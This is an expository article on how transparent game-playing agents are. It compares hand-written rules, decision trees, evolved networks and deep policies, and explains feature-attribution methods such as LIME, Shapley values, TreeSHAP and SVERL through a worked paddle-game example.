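# How transparent are game-playing agents? Hand-written rules, decision trees, evolved networks and deep policies compared

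## What a game-playing agent is and what it means to understand one

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game. In chess, it picks one move per turn. In Pong, an early table-tennis video game, it picks a joystick direction many times a second. Programmers write some agents by hand in a few lines of code. Others are neural networks with millions of numbers set by training, and a person who reads those numbers finds nothing that looks like a reason for a move.

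The field that studies how far people can follow the choices of learning agents is usually called explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières (2025) reviewed more than 250 papers on it in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The field has no agreed definition of "interpretable", and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that claims about how interpretable an agent is depend on how the word is defined.

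### A small paddle game and its vocabulary

A simplified version of Pong shows what the technical terms mean. Three whole numbers from 1 to 10 describe the game at any moment: the heights of the ball (b), the agent's paddle (p) and the opponent's paddle (e). At every step the agent must move its paddle up or down. A reference agent follows a single rule, moving up when b is greater than p and down otherwise. During training the opponent tracks the ball perfectly, so e always equals b.

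A state is a description of the game at one moment. One state of the paddle game is b = 7, p = 4, e = 7, and each named number is a feature. The agent's possible choices, up and down, are its actions. A policy is the rule, in any form, that the agent uses to turn a state into an action. The reference policy gives "up" for this state because 7 is above 4. Other policies give probabilities, such as a 90% chance of up.

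Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. After each action the game returns a number, the reward, which in the paddle game might be one point whenever the paddle meets the ball. The return is the reward that the agent collects over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise in its standard form:

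J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over the games the policy might produce, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, one point now and another three steps later make a return of 1 + 0.9³, or about 1.73. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state onwards. A state with the paddle beside the ball normally has a higher value than one with the paddle nine steps away.

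Programs for board games usually have two further parts, an evaluation function and a search, which Pálsson (2024) describes in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*. The evaluation function scores how good a position is for one side. A crude one for chess counts nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on, and subtracts the opponent's total. In the search, the program looks ahead by trying a move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, and applies the evaluation function to the positions at the end. Pálsson reports that the chess program Stockfish evaluates about 20 million positions for each move. A person can therefore understand every term of an evaluation function and still be unable to retrace how the program chose a move.

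The paddle game has no search, but an agent's play during training doesn't show which rule it follows. Because e equals b throughout training, the rule "move up when e is above p" gives the same action as the reference rule in every training state. An agent that depends on the opponent can therefore play the same games as one that depends on the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found this problem in real Pong in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Pong's built-in opponent constantly follows the ball, so learning agents can come to rely on the opponent's paddle instead.

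### Four kinds of agent

The simplest agent to describe is a list of hand-written rules, in which a programmer has decided what to do in each kind of situation. The reference agent has one rule.

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on features, such as "is b above 5?". Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds an action. A learning algorithm normally chooses the tests.

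An evolved network is a neural network (a chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions) produced by neuroevolution. This procedure randomly changes the weights of many networks, and sometimes their wiring, has them all play the game, and keeps the highest scorers as parents of the next round.

A deep policy is a neural network with several layers. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts all the weights in small steps to raise the return. The network's input is often the raw pixels of the screen, so no single input is designed to represent an object such as the ball.

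A policy's form and how it was made can vary separately. An evolved network may have five connections or five thousand. An algorithm may learn a decision tree directly from the game or produce it by distillation, which trains a simple policy to copy the actions of a more complex one.

### Reading an agent and explaining it afterwards

A designer can build an agent in a form that people can read, or a researcher can explain an unreadable agent's behaviour afterwards. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls the readable kind of agent transparent and the later account a post-hoc explanation. Later usage varies. Qian and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a transparent structure and "explainability" for methods applied after training, whereas Saulières uses "explanation" for both.

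Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but wrong. In one of his examples, one model learned to play a game and a second learned to describe the first model's strategy in words. Training rewarded the second model for explanations that resembled those human players had given. Nothing in that training ensured that the explanations matched the calculation the first model used to choose its moves.

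Distillation can serve either purpose. Suppose a researcher trains a decision tree to copy a deep policy. If the tree then replaces the network as the player, its tests are the policy, and reading them shows how the agent chooses its moves. If the network keeps playing, the tree is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to another model's outputs to explain it. A reader can learn about the network from the tree only to the extent that the copy is accurate. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that surrogates can perform reasonably well but reveal the approximation rather than the original policy.

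Fidelity is how closely an explanation or surrogate matches what the agent computes. For a surrogate policy, a natural measure is the share of states in which it picks the same action as the original. That share depends heavily on which states are counted. For example, "move up when e is above p" can serve as a surrogate for the reference agent. The training games can contain 100 different states, one for each pair of b and p, and the surrogate matches the agent in all of them, a fidelity of 100 per cent. The rules of the game allow 1,000 states, since e could differ from b, and the two policies agree in 670 of those, a fidelity of 67 per cent. Milani and colleagues note more generally that policies that learn by copying rest only on the situations in their examples and may fail in new ones.

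A faithful explanation is not always easy to read. Pálsson describes the usual trade-off, in which a more complex surrogate copies the original better but is harder to understand. In the paddle game, a table listing the reference agent's action in each of the 1,000 states has perfect fidelity, but nobody would learn much from reading it. The surrogate that refers to e fits in one line but is wrong in a third of the states.

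Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as the agent moving the paddle up because the ball, at 7, was higher than the paddle, at 4. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole. Pálsson illustrates the difference with chess. One can ask how much the queen matters to a program's assessment of a particular position, or how much it matters on average, and answering one question does not answer the other.

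Many popular methods for explaining deep policies are local, meaning that they explain one output at a time. This is not enough to predict the agent's next hundred moves. A saliency map colours the parts of the screen or board that most affected one output. Lipton notes that the map may look very different after a change to a single pixel. Shapley values can also explain a single move, by dividing the credit for an output among the features.

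### Two senses of simulatability

The most widely used criterion for transparent agents is simulatability, or how easily a person can work through the policy. Under Lipton's strictest version, a person must be able to "contemplate the entire model at once". In practice, he suggests that a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

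Lipton then observes that the criterion has two senses for models such as decision trees. A reader can work out one answer by following a single path from the top of the tree to a leaf, but reading the whole model means taking in every branch. A tree can grow very large while each path stays short, so single answers may be easy to work out even when the whole tree is hard to read. Kohler and colleagues apply this distinction to game policies, using running time as a numerical stand-in for the first sense and file size for the second.

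In the paddle game, the reference rule compares b with p, but an ordinary decision tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number. Milani and colleagues describe such trees as making only axis-parallel partitions. On a grid with b along one side and p along the other, the border between "up" and "down" runs diagonally, so the tree has to represent it as a staircase, which takes at least 18 tests and 19 leaves. If the tree is well balanced, choosing an action takes only four or five tests. A person could compute a move from this tree in seconds, yet read all 18 tests without noticing that they amount to "follow the ball".

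A very small neural network does the same job with one unit. It multiplies b by 1 and p by −1, adds the results, and outputs "up" if the sum is above zero. The sum is b − p, so a reader needs only subtraction to understand the entire policy. A designer could also shrink the tree to a single test by supplying b − p as a feature, which shows how much a policy's readability can depend on its inputs.

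Lipton concludes from cases like this that no family of models is transparent by nature, since unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees could be less transparent than compact neural networks. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also declines to give an all-purpose definition of interpretability, but offers sparsity as a useful measure for many problems because people can handle at most about seven items at once, give or take two. One path through the staircase tree falls within that limit, but the whole tree is well over it.

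Later work often treats it as settled that trees are more interpretable than networks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) states that studies with human subjects have consistently found this for neural policies, citing Lipton as part of its evidence. Lipton ran no such study and disputes the general claim. The belief has other support in several user studies, cited by Kohler and colleagues, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models made of equations. Those findings apply to trees of the sizes that people saw. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) is more careful and caps the depth of its trees before counting them as simulatable.

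Qian and colleagues tested simulatability directly by giving participants a readable policy and selected states from Atari video games, and asking them to work out by hand which action the agent would take. In their system, a neural network first condenses the screen into 16 numbers, and the readable policy works on those. A participant can succeed without knowing what the numbers mean, for example by checking whether the seventh exceeds a threshold. Lipton treats understanding what the parts mean as a separate property, decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning of its own. The features b, p and e meet that requirement.

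### Why games suit the study

Games let researchers check explanations in ways that are difficult or impossible elsewhere, partly because they can measure an agent's strength by having two versions play each other and counting the wins. Pálsson used this to find out how much particular chess concepts matter to Stockfish. He trained versions of its network on data without the positions that contain a given concept, then had them play against the unmodified version. The loss of strength gave him an independent measure of the concept's importance, which he could compare with the importance suggested by an explanation method.

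Another reason is that an altered position can usually still be played. A researcher can take a pawn off a board and the game can go on, whereas it is hard to know how a classifier should label a photograph of a cat with its head blanked out. Pálsson used this approach in Breakthrough, a small board game in which each side races to get a piece across the board. He removed the pieces that a saliency method had ranked highest or lowest, replayed the game, and recorded how the results changed. A method that ranks pieces correctly should give high ranks to those whose removal makes a player more likely to lose.

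Altering the game and replaying it also exposed the shortcut in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues had deep agents with high scores, and maps of the important screen regions suggested sensible reasons for their actions. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, an agent could no longer catch the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain why the maps had misled people. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a viewer would hope, but did not indicate that the agent was using the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball.

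The same researchers extended the method to more than 30 Atari games by changing values in each game's memory while it runs. In one version of Pong, they read the ball's horizontal speed from memory. Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, they overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value, which freezes the opponent until the ball comes back. The ball and the agent's paddle behave as before.

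An agent's score might drop after such a change simply because the new game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore focused on changes that should make a game easier or leave it equally hard, and recruited 128 people to play 15 of the games in original and altered form. People adapted far better than the agents. Every type of learning agent tested lost a significant part of its score across the altered games, although one, IMPALA, stayed above human level on average. Each agent had learned on one fixed version of a game, so the result is better evidence about what that kind of training produces than about the broad claim in the paper's title.

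In the paddle game, a single altered state is enough to distinguish the reference agent from one that has learned to follow the opponent. When the ball is at 9, the agent's paddle at 5 and the opponent's paddle at 2, a combination that never occurs in training, the reference agent moves up and the other moves down.

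## How feature attribution divides a decision among its inputs

Hiding the opponent's paddle showed that a Pong agent depended on it, but not how much of a particular move was due to that paddle and how much to the ball. Feature attribution methods quantify this by giving each feature a share of the credit for one output of a policy in one state.

Suppose two agents in the paddle game each compute a score and move up when it is above zero. Agent A's score is b − p and agent B's is e − p. Because e always equals b in training, the two agents play identically there. In the state b = 8, p = 3, e = 8, both agents' scores are 5. If b and p are independent and every height is equally likely, the average height is 5.5 and each agent's average score is 0. An attribution for this state therefore divides the difference of 5 from the average score among the agent's inputs.

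### Occlusion, LIME and gradients

Occlusion is the simplest method. A researcher replaces one feature with a neutral value, runs the agent again and records how much the output drops. With 5.5 as the neutral height, replacing either b or p lowers agent A's score from 5 to 2.5, and replacing e has no effect.

These credits add up to 5 because A's score is a simple sum, but occlusion can miss features that can substitute for each other. Suppose an agent scores max(b, e) − p, using whichever of b and e is larger. Both are 8, so replacing only one of them leaves the score at 5. Neither feature gets any credit, although replacing both would halve the score.

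LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple surrogate model around a single state. The researcher makes many altered copies of the state, runs the agent on each, and gives each copy z a weight w(z) that is larger the closer z is to the original. A regression then finds the linear formula that best matches the agent's outputs, choosing the numbers c to minimise

Σ w(z) × [f(z) − (c₀ + c₁b + c₂p + c₃e)]²

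where f(z) is the agent's output and b, p and e are the heights in copy z. The full method also penalises formulas with many terms. The numbers c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the explanation. Without the penalty they come out as 1, −1 and 0 for agent A and as 0, −1 and 1 for agent B, as long as the copies vary b and e separately. If every copy comes from a training game, b and e always move together, and the regression cannot determine which of them the agent uses.

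The result also depends on how close the copies must be to the original. Suppose the researcher fits the formula to agent A's move, coded as 1 for up and 0 for down, and uses only copies in which each height is within two steps of the original. The ball is then at 6 or higher and the paddle at 5 or lower, so the agent moves up in every copy and all three slopes are zero. The slopes for b and p could differ from zero only if the researcher included copies further from the original.

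A gradient method measures how quickly the output changes as one feature changes by a tiny amount. For agent A's score, the rates are 1 for b, −1 for p and 0 for e, the same numbers as LIME's. Gradients can mislead when the output levels off. If agent A turned its score into a probability of moving up with the S-shaped formula 1/(1 + exp(p − b)), the probability in the example state would be 0.993. Raising the ball slightly would add almost nothing, so the gradient for b would be only 0.007, even though lowering the ball to the paddle's level would cut the probability to 0.5.

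Integrated gradients avoid this problem by adding up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline state x′ to the actual state x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here i is the feature, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual state. With a baseline in which all three heights are 5.5, b and p each get about 0.247 and e gets 0. These credits add up to the rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.993. The credits depend on the baseline. If all three heights are 8 in the baseline, b gets 0 and p gets the full 0.493, because only the agent's paddle height differs from the actual state.

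Occlusion and LIME only require running the agent on altered states, so researchers can use them on all four kinds of agent. Gradient methods need access to the network's internals and an output that changes smoothly. They work on an evolved network with smooth units, even though evolution never used a gradient. They fail on a decision tree, whose output is constant within each leaf and jumps between leaves. Saliency maps often display credits from occlusion or gradients, but researchers need separate experiments to determine how far to trust such a map for a trained network.

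### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players who earn it jointly. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds two. Any two parties together have a majority. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party joins second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit, including the party with two seats.

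When the method explains a policy, the players are the features and the payoff is the output. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the output when the agent receives only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in output when feature i is added to S. With three features, the weight in the first bracket is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two.

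Shapley values are appealing partly because no other rule meets all four of these conditions. The credits add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none (efficiency). If a researcher combines two models in a weighted sum, the credits combine in the same way (linearity). Two features that always add the same amount get the same credit (symmetry), and a feature that never adds anything gets zero (nullity). Splitting agent A's score into three equal parts would satisfy every condition except nullity, since e would get a third of the credit for a score that does not depend on it.

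For the agent that scores max(b, e) − p, with 5.5 replacing any missing height, b and e get 1.25 each and p gets 2.5. Here b and e receive the credit that occlusion missed, because each is added before the other in half of the orders.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

A policy normally has no output for a state with features missing, so v(S) needs a rule for filling them in. One rule draws the missing features from a background distribution without regard to the known ones, and averages the agent's outputs. Researchers call this marginal or interventional filling. The other rule is conditional: it averages only over states that agree with the known features. For the paddle game, the two rules give these values of v(S):

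| Known features | Agent A, independent | Agent B, independent | Either agent, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| p | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| e | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| b, p | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| b, e | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| p, e | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| b, p, e | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With independent filling, agent A's credits are 2.5 for b, 2.5 for p and 0 for e, while agent B's are 0, 2.5 and 2.5. These credits show that A follows the ball and B follows the opponent's paddle. With conditional filling, both agents' credits are 1.25 for b, 2.5 for p and 1.25 for e, because knowing the height of the ball is as good as knowing the height of the opponent's paddle. Whichever of the two is added first gets 2.5 and the other gets 0, so each averages 1.25 over all the orders.

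Independent filling distinguishes the agents by running them on states that never occur. When b is 8 and the computer draws e at random, nine draws in ten put the opponent's paddle at a different height from the ball. This is harmless for agents A and B, whose formulas are simple everywhere, but a trained network may do anything in such states. Suppose agent C scores b − p when e equals b, and 0 otherwise. It plays identically to A in training, but drawing the missing heights together from training states gives it credits of 1.625 for b, 1.75 for p and 1.625 for e. These credits depend mostly on what C does in states that never occur in training.

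In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the two rules a catch-22. They cite an attack on independent filling by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that an attribution method feeds them, so the explanations made the models look fair. Conditional filling requires a researcher to model how all the features are related, and it makes the credits depend on which features are listed. If a researcher explains agent A using only b and p, b gets 2.5. Adding e to the list halves b's credit, although the agent is the same.

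Crediting a feature that the agent does not use can still be useful. It can help an auditor check whether a lending model uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Frye and others, whose proposal Kumar and colleagues discuss, add causal knowledge by counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the paddle game, the ball's height determines the height of the opponent's paddle, so b would always come before e. For both agents, b and p would then get 2.5 each and e would get nothing. This correctly identifies the ball as the original source of agent B's information, but hides that B reads the opponent's paddle.

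Independent filling is therefore the better choice for detecting a shortcut, and in a game, a researcher can make the artificial states occur in real play. If the opponent moves at random, some states will have e different from b. With those games as the background distribution, e no longer depends on b, and both rules give the credits that distinguish A from B. The states are still unfamiliar to the agent, so a network as erratic as agent C would remain hard to explain.

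### Sampling and TreeSHAP

The Shapley formula sums over every set of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets. With 30 features there are about a billion. The usual remedy is to sample random feature orders and background states, which requires only running the agent. SHAP, a software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, includes several approximations of this kind. One of them, KernelSHAP, estimates all the credits at once as the coefficients of a weighted regression.

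Approximations can change the ranking of the features. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared SHAP's rankings with exact ones for 3,200 cases from six small datasets with yes-or-no features. The two rankings agreed on every pair of features in only 113 cases, or 3.5%.

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for decision trees without sampling or listing every set of features. It treats a tree's output as a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value if the state reaches it and zero if not. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's credit for the whole tree is the sum of its credits for the individual leaves, and each leaf depends only on the features along its path. When one of these features is missing, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training states that took it.

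Suppose a tree outputs 1 if b is above 5 and p is below 6, and 0 otherwise, and half of the training states pass each test. In the example state, with b = 8 and p = 3, the leaf with value 1 contributes 1 when both features are known, ½ when one is missing and ½ × ½ = ¼ when both are missing. The features each get a credit of 3/8, and these credits add up to the rise from ¼ to 1. Because a leaf's contribution is always a product with one factor for each feature on the path, the algorithm can handle all sets of the same size together. Its running time grows with the number of leaves times the square of the tree's depth, instead of doubling with every feature.

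TreeSHAP has no sampling error, but it is exact only for its own way of filling in missing features, which can differ from the true conditional average. In the small tree, e gets no credit because no test uses it. Kumar and colleagues point out that a tree contains no information about features outside it. True conditional filling would give 1/6 to b, 1/6 to e and 5/12 to p. Even p's credit would differ from 3/8, although p has no connection with e. A later variant of TreeSHAP uses independent filling.

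The method needs the tree itself and the number of training states that reached each leaf. Researchers cannot use it directly on a deep policy or on an agent they can only watch play. Running it on a tree distilled from a deep policy gives credits that are exact for the tree but not for the network.

### Explaining the move, the return and the value estimate

A game-playing agent makes a sequence of decisions, so there is more than one output to explain. Earlier researchers had applied SHAP directly to a policy or to a value function, the part of an agent that estimates future reward. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that neither kind of attribution shows how much a feature matters to the agent's success. Their framework is called SVERL, for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. In the extended version of 2025,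 it covers three quantities, each with its own definition of v(S):

- For the action, v(S) is the average probability of the move over the states the agent visits that share the known features.
- For the expected return, the agent acts on those averaged probabilities whenever it is in the state under study, and follows its normal policy everywhere else. The value v(S) is the return it then expects.
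- For the value estimate, v(S) is the average of the estimates over the visited states that share the known features. The agent's behaviour does not change.

Beechey and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that passes two junctions to show how the three can differ. The sign at the first junction has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second has an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. Each turn costs one point and reaching the destination earns ten, so the expected score is 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second.

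At the first junction, the arrow and the distance together raise the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. Either one is enough to identify the junction, so each gets 0.25. They get nothing for the expected return, because the route to the left is equally short. For the value estimate they get −0.25 each, because they identify the junction as the one worth 8 points, and the average is 8.5. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Guessing would lower the expected return from 9 points to 4, so each feature gets 2.5 for the return.

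Dividing the value estimate among the inputs can hide what matters most to a player. In noughts and crosses, a perfect agent facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the estimate is zero in every state and no square gets any credit. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the agent still has to notice. Dividing the expected return instead gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks in that position.

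The same feature can also get positive or negative credit depending on what is being explained. Beechey and colleagues studied a small version of Mastermind in which the player guesses a two-letter code made of As and Bs. After a first guess of AA, a clue shows that one letter is correct. That clue gets positive credit for the next move and for the expected return because it narrows the code to AB or BA. It gets negative credit for the value estimate because the estimate is lower than it would have been after a clue of zero, which would have left only BB.

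In the paddle game, suppose the ball will reach agent A's side in two steps and agent A's paddle is five steps below the ball. The heights of the ball and the paddle explain why agent A moves up. They contribute nothing to the expected return, because agent A will miss the ball whatever it does. Dividing a value estimate among the inputs would probably give the two heights negative credit, because a wide gap usually means a lost point.

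SVERL normally fills in missing features conditionally, using the states the agent visits. Beechey and colleagues prefer this because an agent's reaction to an impossible state is hard to interpret, but they also allow independent filling. Agents A and B visit the same states and make the same moves in them, so the default gives them identical credits for the action and the return, and for the value estimate if both use the same one. Explaining more quantities therefore does not reveal the shortcut.

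### Making the calculation affordable

An exact SVERL explanation requires averaging over states for every set of features. Beechey and colleagues describe Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit of what is feasible. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beechey and Şimşek present FastSVERL, which replaces the exact calculation with estimates from trained neural networks.

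The first step in explaining an agent's actions is to train a network to predict the probability of each action from a state with some features masked. Many states look the same once masked, and the prediction with the smallest squared error across them is the average of their action probabilities. This average is v(S), where S is the set of features left visible, so one network learns the values for every state and every set of features. A second network then outputs the credits of all the features at once. Its training penalises credits whose sum over a set S differs from v(S) minus the value with no features known, and a final correction makes the credits add up exactly. Explaining the return takes a further network, which estimates how well the agent would do if it could not see certain features in one particular state.

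The researchers checked the accuracy on a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, small enough to calculate exact answers. All the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01. That still allows a typical error of nearly 0.1 per credit, so small credits may be unreliable. Errors also accumulate, because those in the earlier networks carry over to the network that learns the credits.

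In a test on grids of different sizes, the amount of training needed depended on the number of states, and adding features while holding the number of states fixed had little effect. In Mastermind with 24 features, the two networks that explain actions needed about 1.1 million and 730,000 training updates. With 36 features and at least 280 billion states, they needed about 1.2 million and 710,000, whereas an exact calculation would involve 69 billion sets of features for each state. At these sizes, nobody can compute the true credits to check the networks against. The second network's low final error shows that it agrees with the first, which may itself be wrong.

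A variant omits the first network. In place of each v(S) during training, it uses the agent's action probability in one randomly chosen state that matches the known features. The noise from these single draws averages out over many updates. In the eight-feature game, the variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact values of v(S).

Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanation alongside an agent that was still learning. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the error rose sharply when the agent's play changed quickly, but with ten or fifty it stayed fairly low. A researcher could therefore track how the credits shift during training, though this takes much more computation.

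### Can an irrelevant feature get credit?

A separate objection applies to Shapley values even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Huang and Marques-Silva start from sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any feature would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

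One of their examples is a switch with three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1. The output copies x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. In the state (1, 0, 1), the switch selects x₂, so the output is 0. The values of x₁ and x₂ guarantee this output, so x₃ is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 1/8. This is because some orders reveal x₃ before x₁, and learning that x₃ is 1 raises the expected output while the position of the switch is still unknown.

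Shapley values can also give credit to an irrelevant input and none to the input that determines the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two inputs that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs 3/2 if x₂ is 1 and −1/2 if x₂ is 0. In the state (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output. Learning x₁ before x₂ raises the expected output by 1/4, and learning x₁ after x₂ lowers the expected output by 1/4. These changes average to zero, so x₁ has a Shapley value of zero, while x₂, which has no effect when x₁ is 1, gets 1/4.

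These cases also occur in larger models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. By 2026, Létoffé and colleagues had extended the examples to models with continuous inputs and outputs.

One reply is that a Shapley value describes how learning a feature changes the expected output, whereas relevance concerns what guarantees the actual output. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) respond that people will read the credits as importance, so an irrelevant feature should get none. They add that changing the output by altering as few features as possible never requires altering an irrelevant one. Their answer is convincing for a reader who wants to know what settled a particular move. For a reader interested in average effects, the 1/8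 in the switch example is correct because it reflects the states in which the output does copy x₃.

Kumar and colleagues raise a related problem, which is that people may take a positive credit as a reason to increase the input. Suppose a model outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x gets a credit of +2. Someone hoping for a higher output might raise x further, but the output is already at its maximum. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others, in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output meant and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. As of their 2025 paper, Beechey and Şimşek had not run a user study of FastSVERL, though they call such studies essential.

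The critics have since proposed a fix that keeps the Shapley formula. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) trace the fault to the use of the average output as v(S). They instead set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and to 0 if they do not. A feature then gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The drawback is that a set of features that makes a move 99% likely gets the same value, 0, as a set that has no effect.

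Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected credits, with SHAP on eleven datasets. They measured how much the two programs' feature rankings overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1, focusing on the top few features. Mean overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of flower measurements to zero on images of handwritten digits. They report essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the two or three simplest datasets but fair for most of the others. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds per image and SHAP took 281. The comparison shows that the choice of v(S) matters a great deal in practice, but it cannot show which ranking is better, because that depends on accepting relevance as the standard.

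The corrected credits still depend on which states count as possible. Over all 1,000 states of the paddle game, only the ball (b) and the agent's paddle (p) together guarantee that agent A moves up, so b and p get ½ each and e gets nothing. For agent B, p and e get ½ each. For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a sample of states, which can be the training data. If the sample comes from training games, p together with either b or e guarantees the move for both agents. For each agent, p then gets 2/3 and b and e get 1/6 each, so the two agents are indistinguishable again.

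## Agents built from hand-written rules and code

When applied only to training games, several attribution methods cannot distinguish agent A, which follows the ball, from agent B, which follows the opponent's paddle. Anyone who can read the two programs can immediately tell them apart, because agent A's formula does not include the opponent's paddle. Programmers write hand-written agents mainly as ordered rules, behaviour trees or weighted sums, and often combine these forms.

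### Ordered rules, behaviour trees and weighted sums

An ordered rule list is a series of if-then statements. The program tries them from top to bottom and acts on the first one whose condition holds. The reference agent of the paddle game needs two lines:

1. If b is greater than p, move up.
2. Otherwise, move down.

Suppose b = 3, p = 6 and e = 3. The program compares 3 with 6. The first condition is false, so the second line runs and moves the paddle down to 5. The program never reads e. If b and p are both 6, the first condition is false again, so the paddle moves down, away from a ball it was level with. A reader can see this in the code without watching a game.

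Commercial video game developers often arrange rules in a behaviour tree. Its leaves are conditions to test and actions to perform, and its inner nodes control the order. A sequence node runs its children from left to right and stops at the first failure. A selector node tries its children until one succeeds. Each child returns success, failure or "running", and "running" lets an action such as crossing a room continue over many steps. The reference rule becomes a selector with two children. The first is a sequence that tests whether b is above p and then moves up, and the second is the action "move down". When b = 3 and p = 6, the test fails, so the sequence fails and the selector runs "move down". Unlike a decision tree, which follows a single path to one leaf, a behaviour tree may try several branches before one succeeds.

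*Controlled Design of Human-Like Agents with Context-Guided Learning* (Gotojuch, 2025) describes the games industry's hand-authored agents as transparent and highly controllable, but limited in adaptive and human-like behaviour. To add such behaviour while keeping some of that transparency and control, Gotojuch put small learned models inside the behaviour tree of an agent for the commercial game *60 Seconds!*. The agent coped with unfamiliar scenarios but could not outperform the 18,947 human players it was compared with. A reader of such a hybrid can follow which branch is active, but not why a learned node made its choice.

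Board-game programs often use a linear evaluation function, which adds up weighted concepts:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures one concept in the position, such as one side's lead in queens, and each w is that concept's weight, such as 9. For years the chess program Stockfish had a large hand-written evaluation built from terms like these. To choose a move, a program scores the position each possible move would lead to.

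A paddle agent could use this function:

score = −|b − p| − w × |5.5 − p|

The first term is higher when the paddle is closer to the ball, and the second is higher when the paddle is closer to the middle. Suppose w = 0.4, b = 7, p = 4 and the ball stays where it is for one step. Moving up puts the paddle at 5, for a score of −2.2. Moving down puts it at 3, for a score of −5. The 2.8-point advantage of moving up fully explains the decision, with 2 points coming from the ball term and 0.8 from the middle term.

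### What open source code allows

Someone with the source code can check whole classes of cases by reasoning. For example, the two rules imply that the reference agent moves the paddle one step towards the ball's current height whenever the ball and paddle are at different heights. The proof takes one line for each direction and covers 900 of the 1,000 states. A computer could also check a deep policy in all 1,000 states of this small game, but the proof works on a court of any height.

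Another advantage of hand-written rules is that a designer can edit them directly. Suppose the designer wants the paddle to move towards the middle when it is level with the ball. Adding "if b equals p and p is below 5.5, move up" at the top of the list changes the action in exactly 50 of the 1,000 states. Retraining a network to do the same could change its behaviour in any state.

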